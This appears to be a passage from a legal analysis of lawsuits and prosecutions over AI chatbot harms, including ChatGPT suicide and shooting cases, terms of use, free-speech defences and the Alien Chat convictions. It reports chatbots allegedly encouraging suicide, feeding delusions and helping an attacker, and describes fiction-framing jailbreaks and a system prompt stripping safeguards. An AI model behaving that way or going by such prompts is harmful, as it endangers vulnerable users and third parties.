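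The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the answer disturbing and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to work. OpenAI describes the conversations as a bypass of its safeguards, and the family as ordinary use. OpenAI says the complaint quotes the chats selectively, but the full logs it gave the court are sealed, so outsiders can't yet judge which description fits.

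An answer to a complaint lists defences that the company may try to prove later. Neither OpenAI's account of Adam's health nor the parents' account of ChatGPT's behaviour is a finding of fact.

### Twelve cases before one judge

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025, and their lawyers asked the courts to handle them together with Raine. Four of the seven also concern deaths. The people who died in those cases and Raine were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48 years old, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The other three claimants say that ChatGPT injured them psychologically.

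On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court (2026) granted the request and added four later suits, for a total of twelve in the proceeding, numbered JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported the plan, while Matthew Raine and the First County Bank, which had brought one of the later suits, opposed it. Murphy paused all twelve cases until a judge took over the joint proceedings, and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. He decided only that the cases were complex and belonged together, and did not address whether ChatGPT was defective or anyone had misused it.

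Lawyers were still adding to the litigation that autumn. IBTimes UK describes the Wan case as joining the coordinated claims. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits in the same court, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

First County Bank sued for the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The bank alleges that the chatbot accepted and built on his delusions. Later in December 2025, Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, filed a separate suit in federal court. She alleges that ChatGPT convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him.

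OpenAI asked federal judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the second suit because the state case covered the same events. He refused on 13 April 2026. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that a decision about the mother's death might not settle the claim over the son's. ChatGPT might have encouraged violence against others but not self-harm, or the other way round, and OpenAI might have known of one danger but not the other.

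Seeborg's ruling only lets both suits continue. He did not find that ChatGPT caused either death. His distinction is still useful in other cases, because a claimant who alleges a failure to warn must show that the company knew, or should have known, about the particular danger that caused the harm. General evidence that GPT-4o flattered its users would not be enough on its own.

### Testing the misuse defence

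Makers of ordinary products can't escape liability by showing that a customer did something the manual prohibited. California's standard jury instructions allow misuse as a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Foreseeable misuse can reduce the compensation but does not bar the claim.

The weakest part of OpenAI's answer to the Raines is its claim that the misuse was unforeseeable. OpenAI's rules forbid users to ask about self-harm, and it had trained the model to respond to such requests by recommending help, so it had already anticipated that some users would ask. It would have a better argument if it accepted that it expected suicidal users but said it could not have expected one to continue after more than 100 referrals to help.

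That version depends on what OpenAI knew about long conversations. When the Raines sued, the company told The New York Times that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that safety training may degrade in long ones. Semafor's *A new lawsuit against OpenAI could challenge rule protecting online content* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it had learned this "over time". If its staff knew before April 2025, the failure was of a kind they expected. If they learned it from Adam's case, the admission is much less damaging. The dates on test reports and internal messages should show which is right, so the parents' lawyers have good reason to ask for those records.

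The 100 referrals help both sides. They are evidence that the safeguard often worked and that Adam repeatedly received sound advice, but also that the software detected a child in danger about once every three days for nine months and the conversations still continued. A crisis number is useful to someone who has not thought of calling one, but it adds little the hundredth time. The parents can ask why repeated detection did not lead to a stronger measure, such as an alert to a parent or a review by a person.

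OpenAI would be right to say that stronger safeguards can also do harm. Ending every conversation that mentions self-harm, as the parents request, could cut off a teenager who has nobody else to talk to. Alerting a parent could put a child at risk if the parent is part of the problem. Under one of California's two tests for defective design, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers the gravity and likelihood of the danger, whether a safer design was feasible, and that design's cost to the company and drawbacks for other users. OpenAI would therefore have to defend its own design, not just criticise the parents' alternative.

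A user can also get past a refusal by saying that the question is for a story. The signs described earlier for telling a sincere novelist from someone pretending to be one apply here, but they should lead to a different conclusion. Developers know that people in distress often talk about themselves through a character or a friend, so if a user has already mentioned his own suicidal thoughts, a claim of fiction is a reason for more caution. Safety training that accepts the claim without question in that situation has a foreseeable weakness, even if the user lied.

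American courts usually judge a child's conduct by what a reasonable child of the same age, intelligence and experience would do, so OpenAI can't expect a 16-year-old to be as careful as an adult. A developer that lets teenagers use its product should also expect teenagers to break its rules. After the Raines sued, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, according to Thubron. This suggests that a separate rule for minors was feasible, though such rules depend on the company knowing which users are minors.

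A user's state of mind matters mostly to causation. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that broke the link between someone else's carelessness and the death. Many now make exceptions, for example when a hospital fails to protect a patient in its care. The Raines would probably have to argue that OpenAI had taken on a comparable duty, or that ChatGPT helped bring about the state of mind in which Adam acted. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his death, but they do not excuse OpenAI if ChatGPT made things worse, because a defendant is generally liable for the harm it causes even if the injured person was already vulnerable.

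The defence can more easily fault an adult such as Winters for poor judgement than for breaking rules. He asked openly and bypassed no safeguards, but a jury may well expect a 55-year-old with worsening symptoms to doubt a program that told him to wait.

### What terms of use can shift

OpenAI's terms matter in these cases both as rules that users broke and as a contract that assigns the risk. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines that contract and five others from the position of a consumer in the EU. It covers the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and the French service Le Chat as they stood on 6 November 2025. Two readers independently annotated each service's terms using 59 questions, and a third person with experience of legal terms helped them resolve disagreements.

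All six services make the user solely responsible for ensuring that output meets the provider's rules, and liable for that output, in particular if a third party complains. None accepts liability for output, promises accuracy, or explains how a user is supposed to control what the model generates. All except Google's forbid jailbreaking outright.

Pandit and colleagues argue convincingly that these responsibilities are unworkable because users lack the means to fulfil them. The output depends on the user's words, but also on training, hidden instructions and filters that only the provider can change. A user who dislikes an answer can reword the question, but that may not produce a better one. The contract's ban on jailbreaking and reverse engineering also prevents users from finding out how the model works.

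The study covers what the terms say, but courts decide whether they are binding. In many places, they won't bind someone who has been physically injured. EU law lists clauses that exclude a seller's liability for a consumer's death or injury as potentially unfair, and British law does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. American courts generally refuse to let the maker of a defective consumer product disclaim liability for injuries. For services, many states enforce an adult's clear waiver of liability for ordinary negligence, but usually not for gross negligence.

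Several injured people in these cases were not parties to the contract or can cancel it. In most American states minors can cancel most of their contracts, which helps the families of the 16-year-old and the 17-year-old. Suzanne Adams was not the user, so her son could not sign away her estate's claim by accepting the terms.

The sentence about not treating output as the sole source of truth is a warning, not a waiver. Its value depends on whether it reached the user in time and matched the way the company presented the product. Pandit and colleagues cite earlier research showing that few people read terms of use, and they note that EU consumer law takes account of what a company advertises. A warning in those terms carries little weight when the company promotes the service for health questions. A clear message beside the answer, such as "dizziness with unstable blood pressure needs a doctor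 today", would carry more.

Terms of use still help a developer by giving it powers, such as suspending an account over self-harm requests. But if OpenAI's contract gives it that power and the company never used it, the terms become evidence that it had a precaution available.

### Product or service

Strict liability traditionally covers defective products but not services, so a person injured by a service has to prove negligence. California's product liability law has covered tangible goods, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues for extending it to social media. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that courts have typically treated software as a service.

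| Issue | Strict liability for a product | Negligence in a service |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The claimant need not prove it | The claimant must prove it |
| Terms of use | The maker can't disclaim liability for injury | A clear waiver may bind an adult |
| Later safety changes, such as the withdrawal of GPT-4o | The claimant may use them as evidence of a defect | The claimant may not use them to prove carelessness |

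OpenAI has described ChatGPT in the coordinated cases as a software-based service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If a court agreed that ChatGPT was a service and not a product, the claimants' cases would be harder. The article goes too far in treating that as decisive, because the claimants also allege negligence, which does not require a product.

The leading decision is Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot character on Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented personalities. In 2024 she sued the company, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that the chatbot was a service and its output was expression. In May 2025 the court allowed most of the case to continue. According to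 *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, a Moody's analysis for insurers, the judge treated missing age checks and the lack of a way to report problems as defects in the product's features, separate from the ideas and expressions in the conversations.

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling decided. The National Law Review article reads it as holding that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. Both readings are understandable, because the court treated the app as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from its design, but did so on a motion to dismiss, when judges assume the facts alleged in the complaint are true. Garcia did not have to prove a defect at that stage, and the parties settled before the court reached the merits. The ruling does not bind judges in California,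 though they can follow its reasoning.

The judge also kept Google in the case as a possible component maker. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technology and infrastructure essential to the app and had played a substantial part in integrating its models into it. If courts adopt this theory, a developer that helps build its model into another company's app might share liability for the app's defects.

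A chatbot's design is easier to separate from its words in some complaints than in others. A missing age check has nothing to do with what the chatbot writes. Flattery is harder to classify, because a developer chooses it in training but users encounter it only in what the chatbot writes. Wrong medical advice is the hardest, because the injury comes directly from the content of an answer.

In 1991 an American federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The judges held that the ideas in a book are not a product. They distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments, and suggested that software might also count as a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. A chatbot resembles the encyclopedia when it explains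 epilepsy but is closer to the chart when it calculates a day-by-day schedule for a particular patient. The Wans could make the comparison to the chart if OpenAI compares ChatGPT to a book.

California's social media litigation gives claimants some encouragement. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed a young user. On 9 June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed her regardless of its content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* notes that Meta expects to win on appeal. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect. Meta's users write the posts and Meta designs the feed, so a jury can consider the two separately. OpenAI's model produces both the content and the way it is presented, which makes the design harder to isolate but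 also makes it harder for OpenAI to attribute the words to someone else.

### The free-speech defence

The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech, and a court order to pay damages can count as punishment. Character Technologies argued that its chatbot's words were speech that its users had a right to receive. In the May 2025 ruling, the judge accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". In July the court refused them permission to appeal early, and the later settlement left that question undecided. The ruling did not address Section 230 directly, so that law did not protect the defendants either.

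The judge's phrase has received more attention than it warrants. She left the defendants free to make a better argument later, and they have one. People have a right to read material regardless of who or what produced it, and a state that banned chatbots from discussing a political party would presumably violate that right. A court might well accept that much of what ChatGPT writes is protected.

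Free-speech protection for chatbot output would not end the injury cases. Courts hold doctors and lawyers liable when their careless advice injures a patient or client, even though that advice is speech. Defamation law also penalises speech, within constitutional limits. Holding OpenAI liable for every discouraging sentence would raise a serious free-speech problem, but holding it liable for failing to check users' ages would raise a much smaller one.

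The defence is strongest against claims that a chatbot encouraged suicide. Four of the coordinated suits rely on a California statute that makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. The families argue that breaking a safety law is negligence in itself. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down part of a similar law, ruling that the state could punish assisting a suicide but not advising or encouraging one. OpenAI can cite that decision and argue that "deliberately" requires an intention that neither a model nor anyone at the company had. The families would then do better to focus on the allegations of practical help and on the chatbot's design.

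### Eight state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had filed the first such suit in June. The eight allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe although it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others, according to the Associated Press's *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026). Several complaints focus on claims that ChatGPT was suitable for children under 13.

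These suits avoid several problems that the families face. A state that alleges deceptive marketing has to show that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading, but usually not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Whether a teenager broke the terms of use has little bearing on whether the company misled his parents before he opened an account, and the state is not a party to those terms. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims, so it matters less whether generated text is speech. Consumer protection law may also apply whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

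The states still have to identify what OpenAI promised. "Safe" can be a vague slogan, but evidence can contradict a claim that ChatGPT suits a certain age group. OpenAI's repeated public warnings that its safeguards fail will help its defense. The attorneys general may reply that parents saw the marketing and not the safety documents.

They also allege a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. Report.az's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), citing Reuters, says this claim rests on harm to residents' health. States used the same theory against opioid makers with mixed results, and Oklahoma's highest court rejected it in 2021. Judges who share that court's concern that nuisance law could displace the law on defective products may reject it here too.

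The attorneys general want damages, civil penalties and orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Some ask for the deletion of personal data that they say OpenAI collected unlawfully from minors. They also want to bar the company from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. That demand has little to do with the injuries in the complaints, and a judge may doubt that consumer protection law supports it. An OpenAI spokesman told The Verge that no system is perfect and that the company would keep improving protections such as parental controls, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*.

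A win for the states would not compensate the Raines or the Wans directly, because penalties normally go to the state. The families could still benefit from documents that become public in the state cases, especially any that show when OpenAI learned that its safeguards weakened in long conversations.

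## Violence and other crimes committed with a chatbot's help

When a ChatGPT user attacks somebody else, the victim hasn't broken the terms of use or ignored a warning, so OpenAI can't use most of the arguments it made against the Raines and Scott Winters. It can still argue that it owed the victim no duty, that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation, and that the answer told the attacker nothing he couldn't have found in public sources. Claimants are testing all three arguments in American federal courts after two mass shootings, at Florida State University in April 2025 and in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026.

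### Duty, causation and public information

American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. If a train passenger overhears a man planning a robbery and says nothing, the victim can't sue her for it. Her position changes if she helped create the danger, for instance by lending him a gun, or if she had a special relationship with him, as a prison has with an inmate. Much of the argument over the shootings is therefore about how to describe OpenAI's role. Ordinary duties of care apply more readily to a claim about ChatGPT's answers, because OpenAI supplied them, while a claim that OpenAI failed to call the police usually requires a special relationship.

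To prove causation, a claimant must show that the company's conduct made a real difference to the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* notes that California judges ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor". The claimant must also show that the crime did not break the chain of causation. Courts once treated a deliberate crime as a break almost automatically, but many now refuse to do so when the crime is the very risk that made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves the street door unlocked in a building with frequent burglaries can't avoid liability just by blaming the burglar. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests that could "meaningfully enable violence", according to The Star's *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026), so it would struggle to argue that violence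 by users is unforeseeable in general. It can more plausibly argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular attack from what that user typed.

The argument that the information was already public is partly about causation, since an attacker who could have found a fact in two minutes with a search engine would probably have gone ahead without the chatbot. It also supports a free-speech defence, because American governments can rarely penalise the publication of ordinary facts. The argument is strongest when the chatbot supplied a single fact. It weakens as the chatbot gives more help, such as choosing among options, fitting its advice to one place, or answering follow-up questions from someone who might otherwise have given up. It does not answer a claim that the chatbot encouraged the attacker.

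### The Florida State University suits

Prosecutors accuse Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student, of killing two men near the student union on 17 April 2025. One was Tiru Chabba, a catering company executive who was on campus for work. His widow sued Ikner and OpenAI over his death (Joshi, 2026, *Complaint*). Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting* reports that she is suing Ikner for battery and wrongful death, and OpenAI for negligence.

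Joshi alleges that ChatGPT identified Ikner's guns and ammunition from photographs and explained how to use them. According to WLRN's *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (2026), the chat logs show that ChatGPT also told him when the student union would be busiest, and he opened fire during that time. ChatGPT explained the safety catch on his shotgun three minutes before the first shot.

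That last answer is the most shocking, but it may not help Joshi much in court. She alleges in her own complaint that the shotgun failed to fire and that Ikner went back to his car for the handgun he used to kill Chabba. If so, she has to rely on what ChatGPT told him about the handgun and the crowd. OpenAI can reply that students already know the union is full at lunchtime.

Joshi's complaint about the conversation as a whole avoids this difficulty. Orlando Weekly reports that Florida Phoenix journalists reviewed 13,000 messages, which began in March 2024 and ended minutes before the shooting. WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting* reports that in the hours before the shooting Ikner asked about suicide, how the country would react to a shooting at the university, and how many victims it usually takes to attract the media. A criminology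 student could ask any one of these questions, but Joshi argues that "any thinking human" who read them together would have known an attack was imminent, and that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to pass such conversations to a person.

For this claim, the timing of the messages matters more than their content. If the pattern became clear only that morning, a reviewer would have had to read the conversation, reach a decision and get the police to the campus before noon. Joshi would have a much better case if the pattern was visible weeks earlier. She also alleges that ChatGPT fed Ikner's delusions and emboldened him. That allegation doesn't depend on a reviewer, but she has to show how much of his resolve came from the chatbot.

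Others have since sued, including a survivor of the FSU shooting who filed against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Mall and Askins, each in a *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, sued Sam Altman personally as well as OpenAI.

OpenAI began asking the court to dismiss the cases in September. It argued that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the attack, according to Curley (2026) in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. On 14 October, Joshi replied that OpenAI could not hide behind the First Amendment, according to Capriel (2026) in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A week later, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three suits at once, arguing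 that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, as Field (2026) reports. The claimants amended their complaints, and on 25 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026). At the end of November, the court had not decided whether any of the suits could go forward.

Florida's test for duty of care is generous to plaintiffs, which helps Joshi somewhat. The state's courts generally recognise a duty when the defendant's own conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk for other people. OpenAI avoids this test by describing the case as a failure to warn about someone else's plans. Joshi needs the judge to treat ChatGPT's replies as OpenAI's own conduct. The size of the log helps her, since a company that exchanged thousands of messages with the attacker did more than stay silent.

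The closest precedent on factual information is a 1997 ruling about a book. A federal appeals court let the relatives of three murder victims sue Paladin Press, which had published a manual for contract killers that the murderer followed closely. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect the publisher, even though it had only printed instructions. But Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it meant to help would-be killers. OpenAI has made no such concession, and ChatGPT gives hunters and police recruits the same answers about guns that it gives people planning a crime.

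### The Tumbler Ridge suits

Jesse Van Rootselaar was 18 when she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account. The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the lawsuits covered in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI closed the account and did not tell the police. The company says it learned only after the attack that she had a second account.

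Seven families sued OpenAI in April 2026. In September, thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, also sued. The province and the school district added their own claims. By November, 41 suits were before Judge Corley in San Francisco, according to Infobae. The earliest complaints allege that OpenAI failed to warn the police and that it aided and abetted the shooting.

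The claimants say that two employees who reviewed the account in June 2025 found a credible threat and recommended telling the Canadian police. The September complaints add that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by public affairs chief Chris Lehane, overruled them to protect the company's image. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the decision, and said that investigators do not report to him. The motive would matter a great deal to punitive damages but much less to negligence, where a jury would ask whether a careful company that had seen the same messages would have called the police.

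OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police. In April 2026 it described that threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" and said that mental health experts help with borderline cases. If the same test applied in June 2025, both sides could be right, since staff may have found the threat credible while others at the company decided it was not imminent. The test would also fit badly with closing accounts, because a company that bans a user can no longer see whether her plans are becoming imminent.

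One claimant, Mark Stacey, whose wife was among the victims, invoked the rule for psychotherapists to establish a duty. The rule comes from the killing of Tatiana Tarasoff in 1969. A student had told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a woman whom the psychologist could easily have identified. Campus police detained the student briefly and let him go, nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the person in danger. The legislature later limited the duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

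OpenAI answered on 18 November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, according to Infobae and *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026). That is true, and the statute covers only professionals. Stacey's better argument is that the 1976 court cared less about the licence than about the relationship, which gave the therapist private knowledge of a danger and some ability to judge it. On that reasoning, the therapist should be compared with the employees who read the messages and allegedly found them credible. But they had never met Van Rootselaar, and a therapist who has spent hours with a patient can better tell a threat from a fantasy.

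Even a court that treated OpenAI like a therapist would have to find an identifiable victim. In 1980 California's Supreme Court rejected a claim against a county that had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood. After his release, he killed one. OpenAI says that no message mentioned the school. The woman who sued as Jane Doe over her ex-boyfriend's stalking has a much stronger case on this point because she had reported him to OpenAI herself.

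The claimants also have to show that warning the police would probably have prevented the attack eight months later. Officers might have visited, removed any guns they found, or put Van Rootselaar in touch with a doctor, and then lost interest by the autumn. OpenAI names police officers, mental health providers and school officials among the Canadian witnesses it needs, presumably to argue that other people knew of the danger and could have acted.

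The aiding claim must also overcome a 2023 US Supreme Court ruling. The court held unanimously that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by failing to remove the group from their services, because aiding required conscious and culpable participation. The claimants can answer that ChatGPT writes individual replies and that OpenAI had already singled out this user. Corley has allowed the parties to redact guidance on explosives and other weapons from the chat logs, which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the replies contained nothing worth withholding.

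If OpenAI persuades the court that the Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada, none of these questions will be answered in California. In its September motion, quoted in MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), the company argues that the witnesses and much of the evidence are beyond the reach of a Californian court's orders. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company had filed dozens of motions to dismiss by 18 September. The choice of country also affects how much money victims could receive, because Canadian courts cap compensation for pain and suffering at a few hundred thousand dollars. One victim dropped a Canadian suit to sue in California.

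OpenAI says that British Columbia's interest in the case outweighs California's. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that British Columbia itself chose to sue in California, which somewhat weakens that claim. There would still be witnesses who can't be made to attend. On 17 December 2026, Corley will hear the motion and a request from Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, to open the records. She refused a blanket seal on 3 December, which may already have given Dow Jones much of what it wanted.

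### Whether watching users creates a duty

OpenAI says it knew nothing in the Florida cases, but it can't say that in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because its system flagged the messages and its staff read them. If the duty depends on knowledge, a company that never looks at its users' conversations would be safer in court than one that does, which would give developers a reason not to look.

American internet law has already dealt with whether monitoring a service should make a company more liable for what appears on it. In 1991 a federal court in New York cleared the online service CompuServe of libel over material it had not reviewed. Four years later a state court in New York held that Prodigy, another online service, could be liable for a user's post because it screened its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 the following year, partly so that companies would not be held liable for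 screening what users post.

Congress requires American online services to report child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but doesn't require them to search for it. As a result, a service that searches hard makes many reports, while one that never searches can lawfully make almost none.

Courts can narrow the gap by asking what a careful company should have known as well as what it did know. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, by the law firm partner Rinkerman, lists a duty to identify likely misuse among the core unsettled issues. Under a "should have known" rule, a large developer would gain nothing by switching off monitoring to avoid knowledge. In criminal cases, doing so could even count against the developer, because American courts treat deliberate avoidance of a fact as knowledge of it. The rule would be fair to OpenAI and its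 direct competitors, which have the staff and the data to comply. Expecting the same vigilance would be unreasonable for a school running a homework chatbot, and impossible for a developer whose published model runs on other people's computers.

A duty to look has a price that people other than the developer pay. Suppose that a service has 500 million users, of whom 50 will discuss an attack and carry it out within the year. An automated system spots 45 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else, which is

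500,000,000 × 0.0001 = 50,000 people

If the company sent every flag to the police, it would report about 1,100 innocent people for each attacker. At four hours a case, checking the reports would take around 110 officers working full time for a year, which the world's police forces could probably manage. The greater harm would be to the 50,000 innocent people, some of them novelists and some already in distress, whom police would visit at home. Others would stop confiding in the chatbot. A dissenting judge in the Tarasoff case likewise argued that patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment and that violence would rise as a result.

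Human review greatly reduces the share of innocent people among those reported. If reviewers dismiss 99% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones, the company reports about 500 innocent people and 40 attackers, or about 12 to 1. This is why the alleged staff recommendation matters in the Tumbler Ridge cases. A company has much stronger grounds for calling the police when trained reviewers have read an account and judged it dangerous than when a system has only flagged it. A modest rule would therefore require little of a company that has only an automated flag, and a great deal of one whose own reviewers recommended a report.

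Even if the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, covers chatbots, it lets a service alert the authorities voluntarily in an emergency that threatens someone's life. The April suits ask the court to make referrals to the police mandatory. After the attack, OpenAI agreed to new policies on how it works with Canadian police, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

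### Criminal liability of users and developers

Users who commit crimes with a chatbot's help are as guilty as if they had used a library. A jailbreak makes their legal position worse, because disguising a request is good evidence of planning. It is harder to say whether anyone else can be held criminally liable.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains that under English law an accessory must encourage or assist a crime and must intend to do so. Very little encouragement is enough. The Court of Appeal said in one case that a man gives enough if he answers "oh goody" to someone who says he will kill the man's wife. Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he meant to assassinate the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." He got into the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow before police arrested him. The judge who sentenced him in 2023 found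 that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. A friend who had written the same words would probably have been guilty as an accessory, but software has no intent, and the judge did not focus on Replika's liability.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026 and said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". According to Newsmax's *Florida Opens ChatGPT Criminal Inquiry* (2026), Florida treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal. The state has demanded OpenAI's internal policies and training materials on threats of harm.

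Uthmeier concedes the main weakness of the case, which is that ChatGPT is not a person. Prosecutors would need a human being at OpenAI whose state of mind they could attribute to the company. To be guilty of helping with a murder, a person normally has to intend it to happen, and Joshi's own complaint is that nobody at OpenAI noticed what Ikner was planning. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime" and called it a general-purpose tool. According to WPTV, the company also says it identified the account after the shooting and gave the information to the police.

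Prosecutors might do better with a charge that doesn't require intent to kill. Florida's manslaughter law covers killing by culpable negligence, or reckless disregard for human life. American prosecutors have used charges of this kind against companies, and the utility PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its badly maintained equipment started a wildfire in California. That case differs from this one, however, because no murderer was involved in the deaths. In September Uthmeier said he would seek new laws imposing criminal penalties on companies whose AI aids or abets crimes, according to WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). His plan suggests some doubt about the existing laws.

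The Florida Attorney General is also suing OpenAI and Altman in civil court, where the intent requirements that make a murder charge so difficult don't apply. He filed the *Complaint* (2026) on 1 June, and in September he asked the court to stop OpenAI training new models without independent oversight.

A jailbreak would make a developer's intent even harder to prove. If the user had to get past a refusal, the developer had evidently tried to withhold the answer, and a user who invented a harmless purpose hid the criminal one, which an accomplice has to know. Negligence requires neither intent nor knowledge of the particular crime. The victim has to show only that a careful developer would have expected the trick and guarded against it. An old test report describing the same weakness could therefore help clear the company of aiding a murder and also help the victim's family win damages. Press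 accounts describe Ikner's messages as plain questions, so OpenAI may not be able to make the jailbreak argument in Florida.

Krook proposes new offences to fill the gap. Users would commit a crime by knowingly bypassing an AI's guardrails, and would be strictly liable for risks that everybody knows about. Developers would be strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. The user offence would need limits, because security researchers bypass guardrails in their work, and a schoolboy might do so by persuading an AI maths tutor to solve a problem for him. Restricting it to people with a criminal purpose would exclude both, though the law on attempts and conspiracy already covers many people with that purpose.

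### The Alien Chat convictions

Intent is much easier to prove against a business that removes the safeguards itself. The two creators of Alien Chat, a Chinese companion app, were deployers because they built it on foreign models. ComplexDiscovery's *When AI Becomes Accomplice* reports that in September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months for producing obscene material for profit. The app had 116,000 registered users and had taken in more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) from 24,000 paying subscribers.

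The best evidence was the system prompt, because it put the creators' purpose in writing. Its instructions allowed explicit sexual content and told the model that it could be "unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". Investigators also examined 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of them, about 29%, as obscene under Chinese law. That share can't be extended to the app's free users, who may have used it differently. The creators reviewed the characters' background stories but not the conversations.

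Chinese rules made the case simpler than it would be elsewhere, since they give the provider of a generative AI service the legal responsibilities of a content producer. Obscene output can also be an offence in itself, even if no user goes on to hurt anyone. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, questions why the people who supplied the tool should go to prison when the users who held the explicit conversations face no charge. Xu Hao, a Beijing lawyer, replies that the chats may look private but the service is public. The suppliers' profits are another reason to treat them differently from the users.

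The creators have appealed. They say they changed the prompts to make conversations livelier and to meet users' emotional needs, and their lawyer argues that the foreign models were prone to explicit replies anyway. By early 2026 the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court had postponed the hearing to get expert opinions on what caused the obscene output and how much the prompts contributed.

If the experts rerun the models with and without the disputed instructions, a large difference would confirm the conviction's reasoning. If the models wrote explicit replies just as often without them, the instructions would still show that the creators wanted such replies, but not that they caused them. The judges would then have to decide whether selling the output is a crime when the creators wanted it and knew about it but did little to cause it.

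## Losses caused by instructions that outsiders plant

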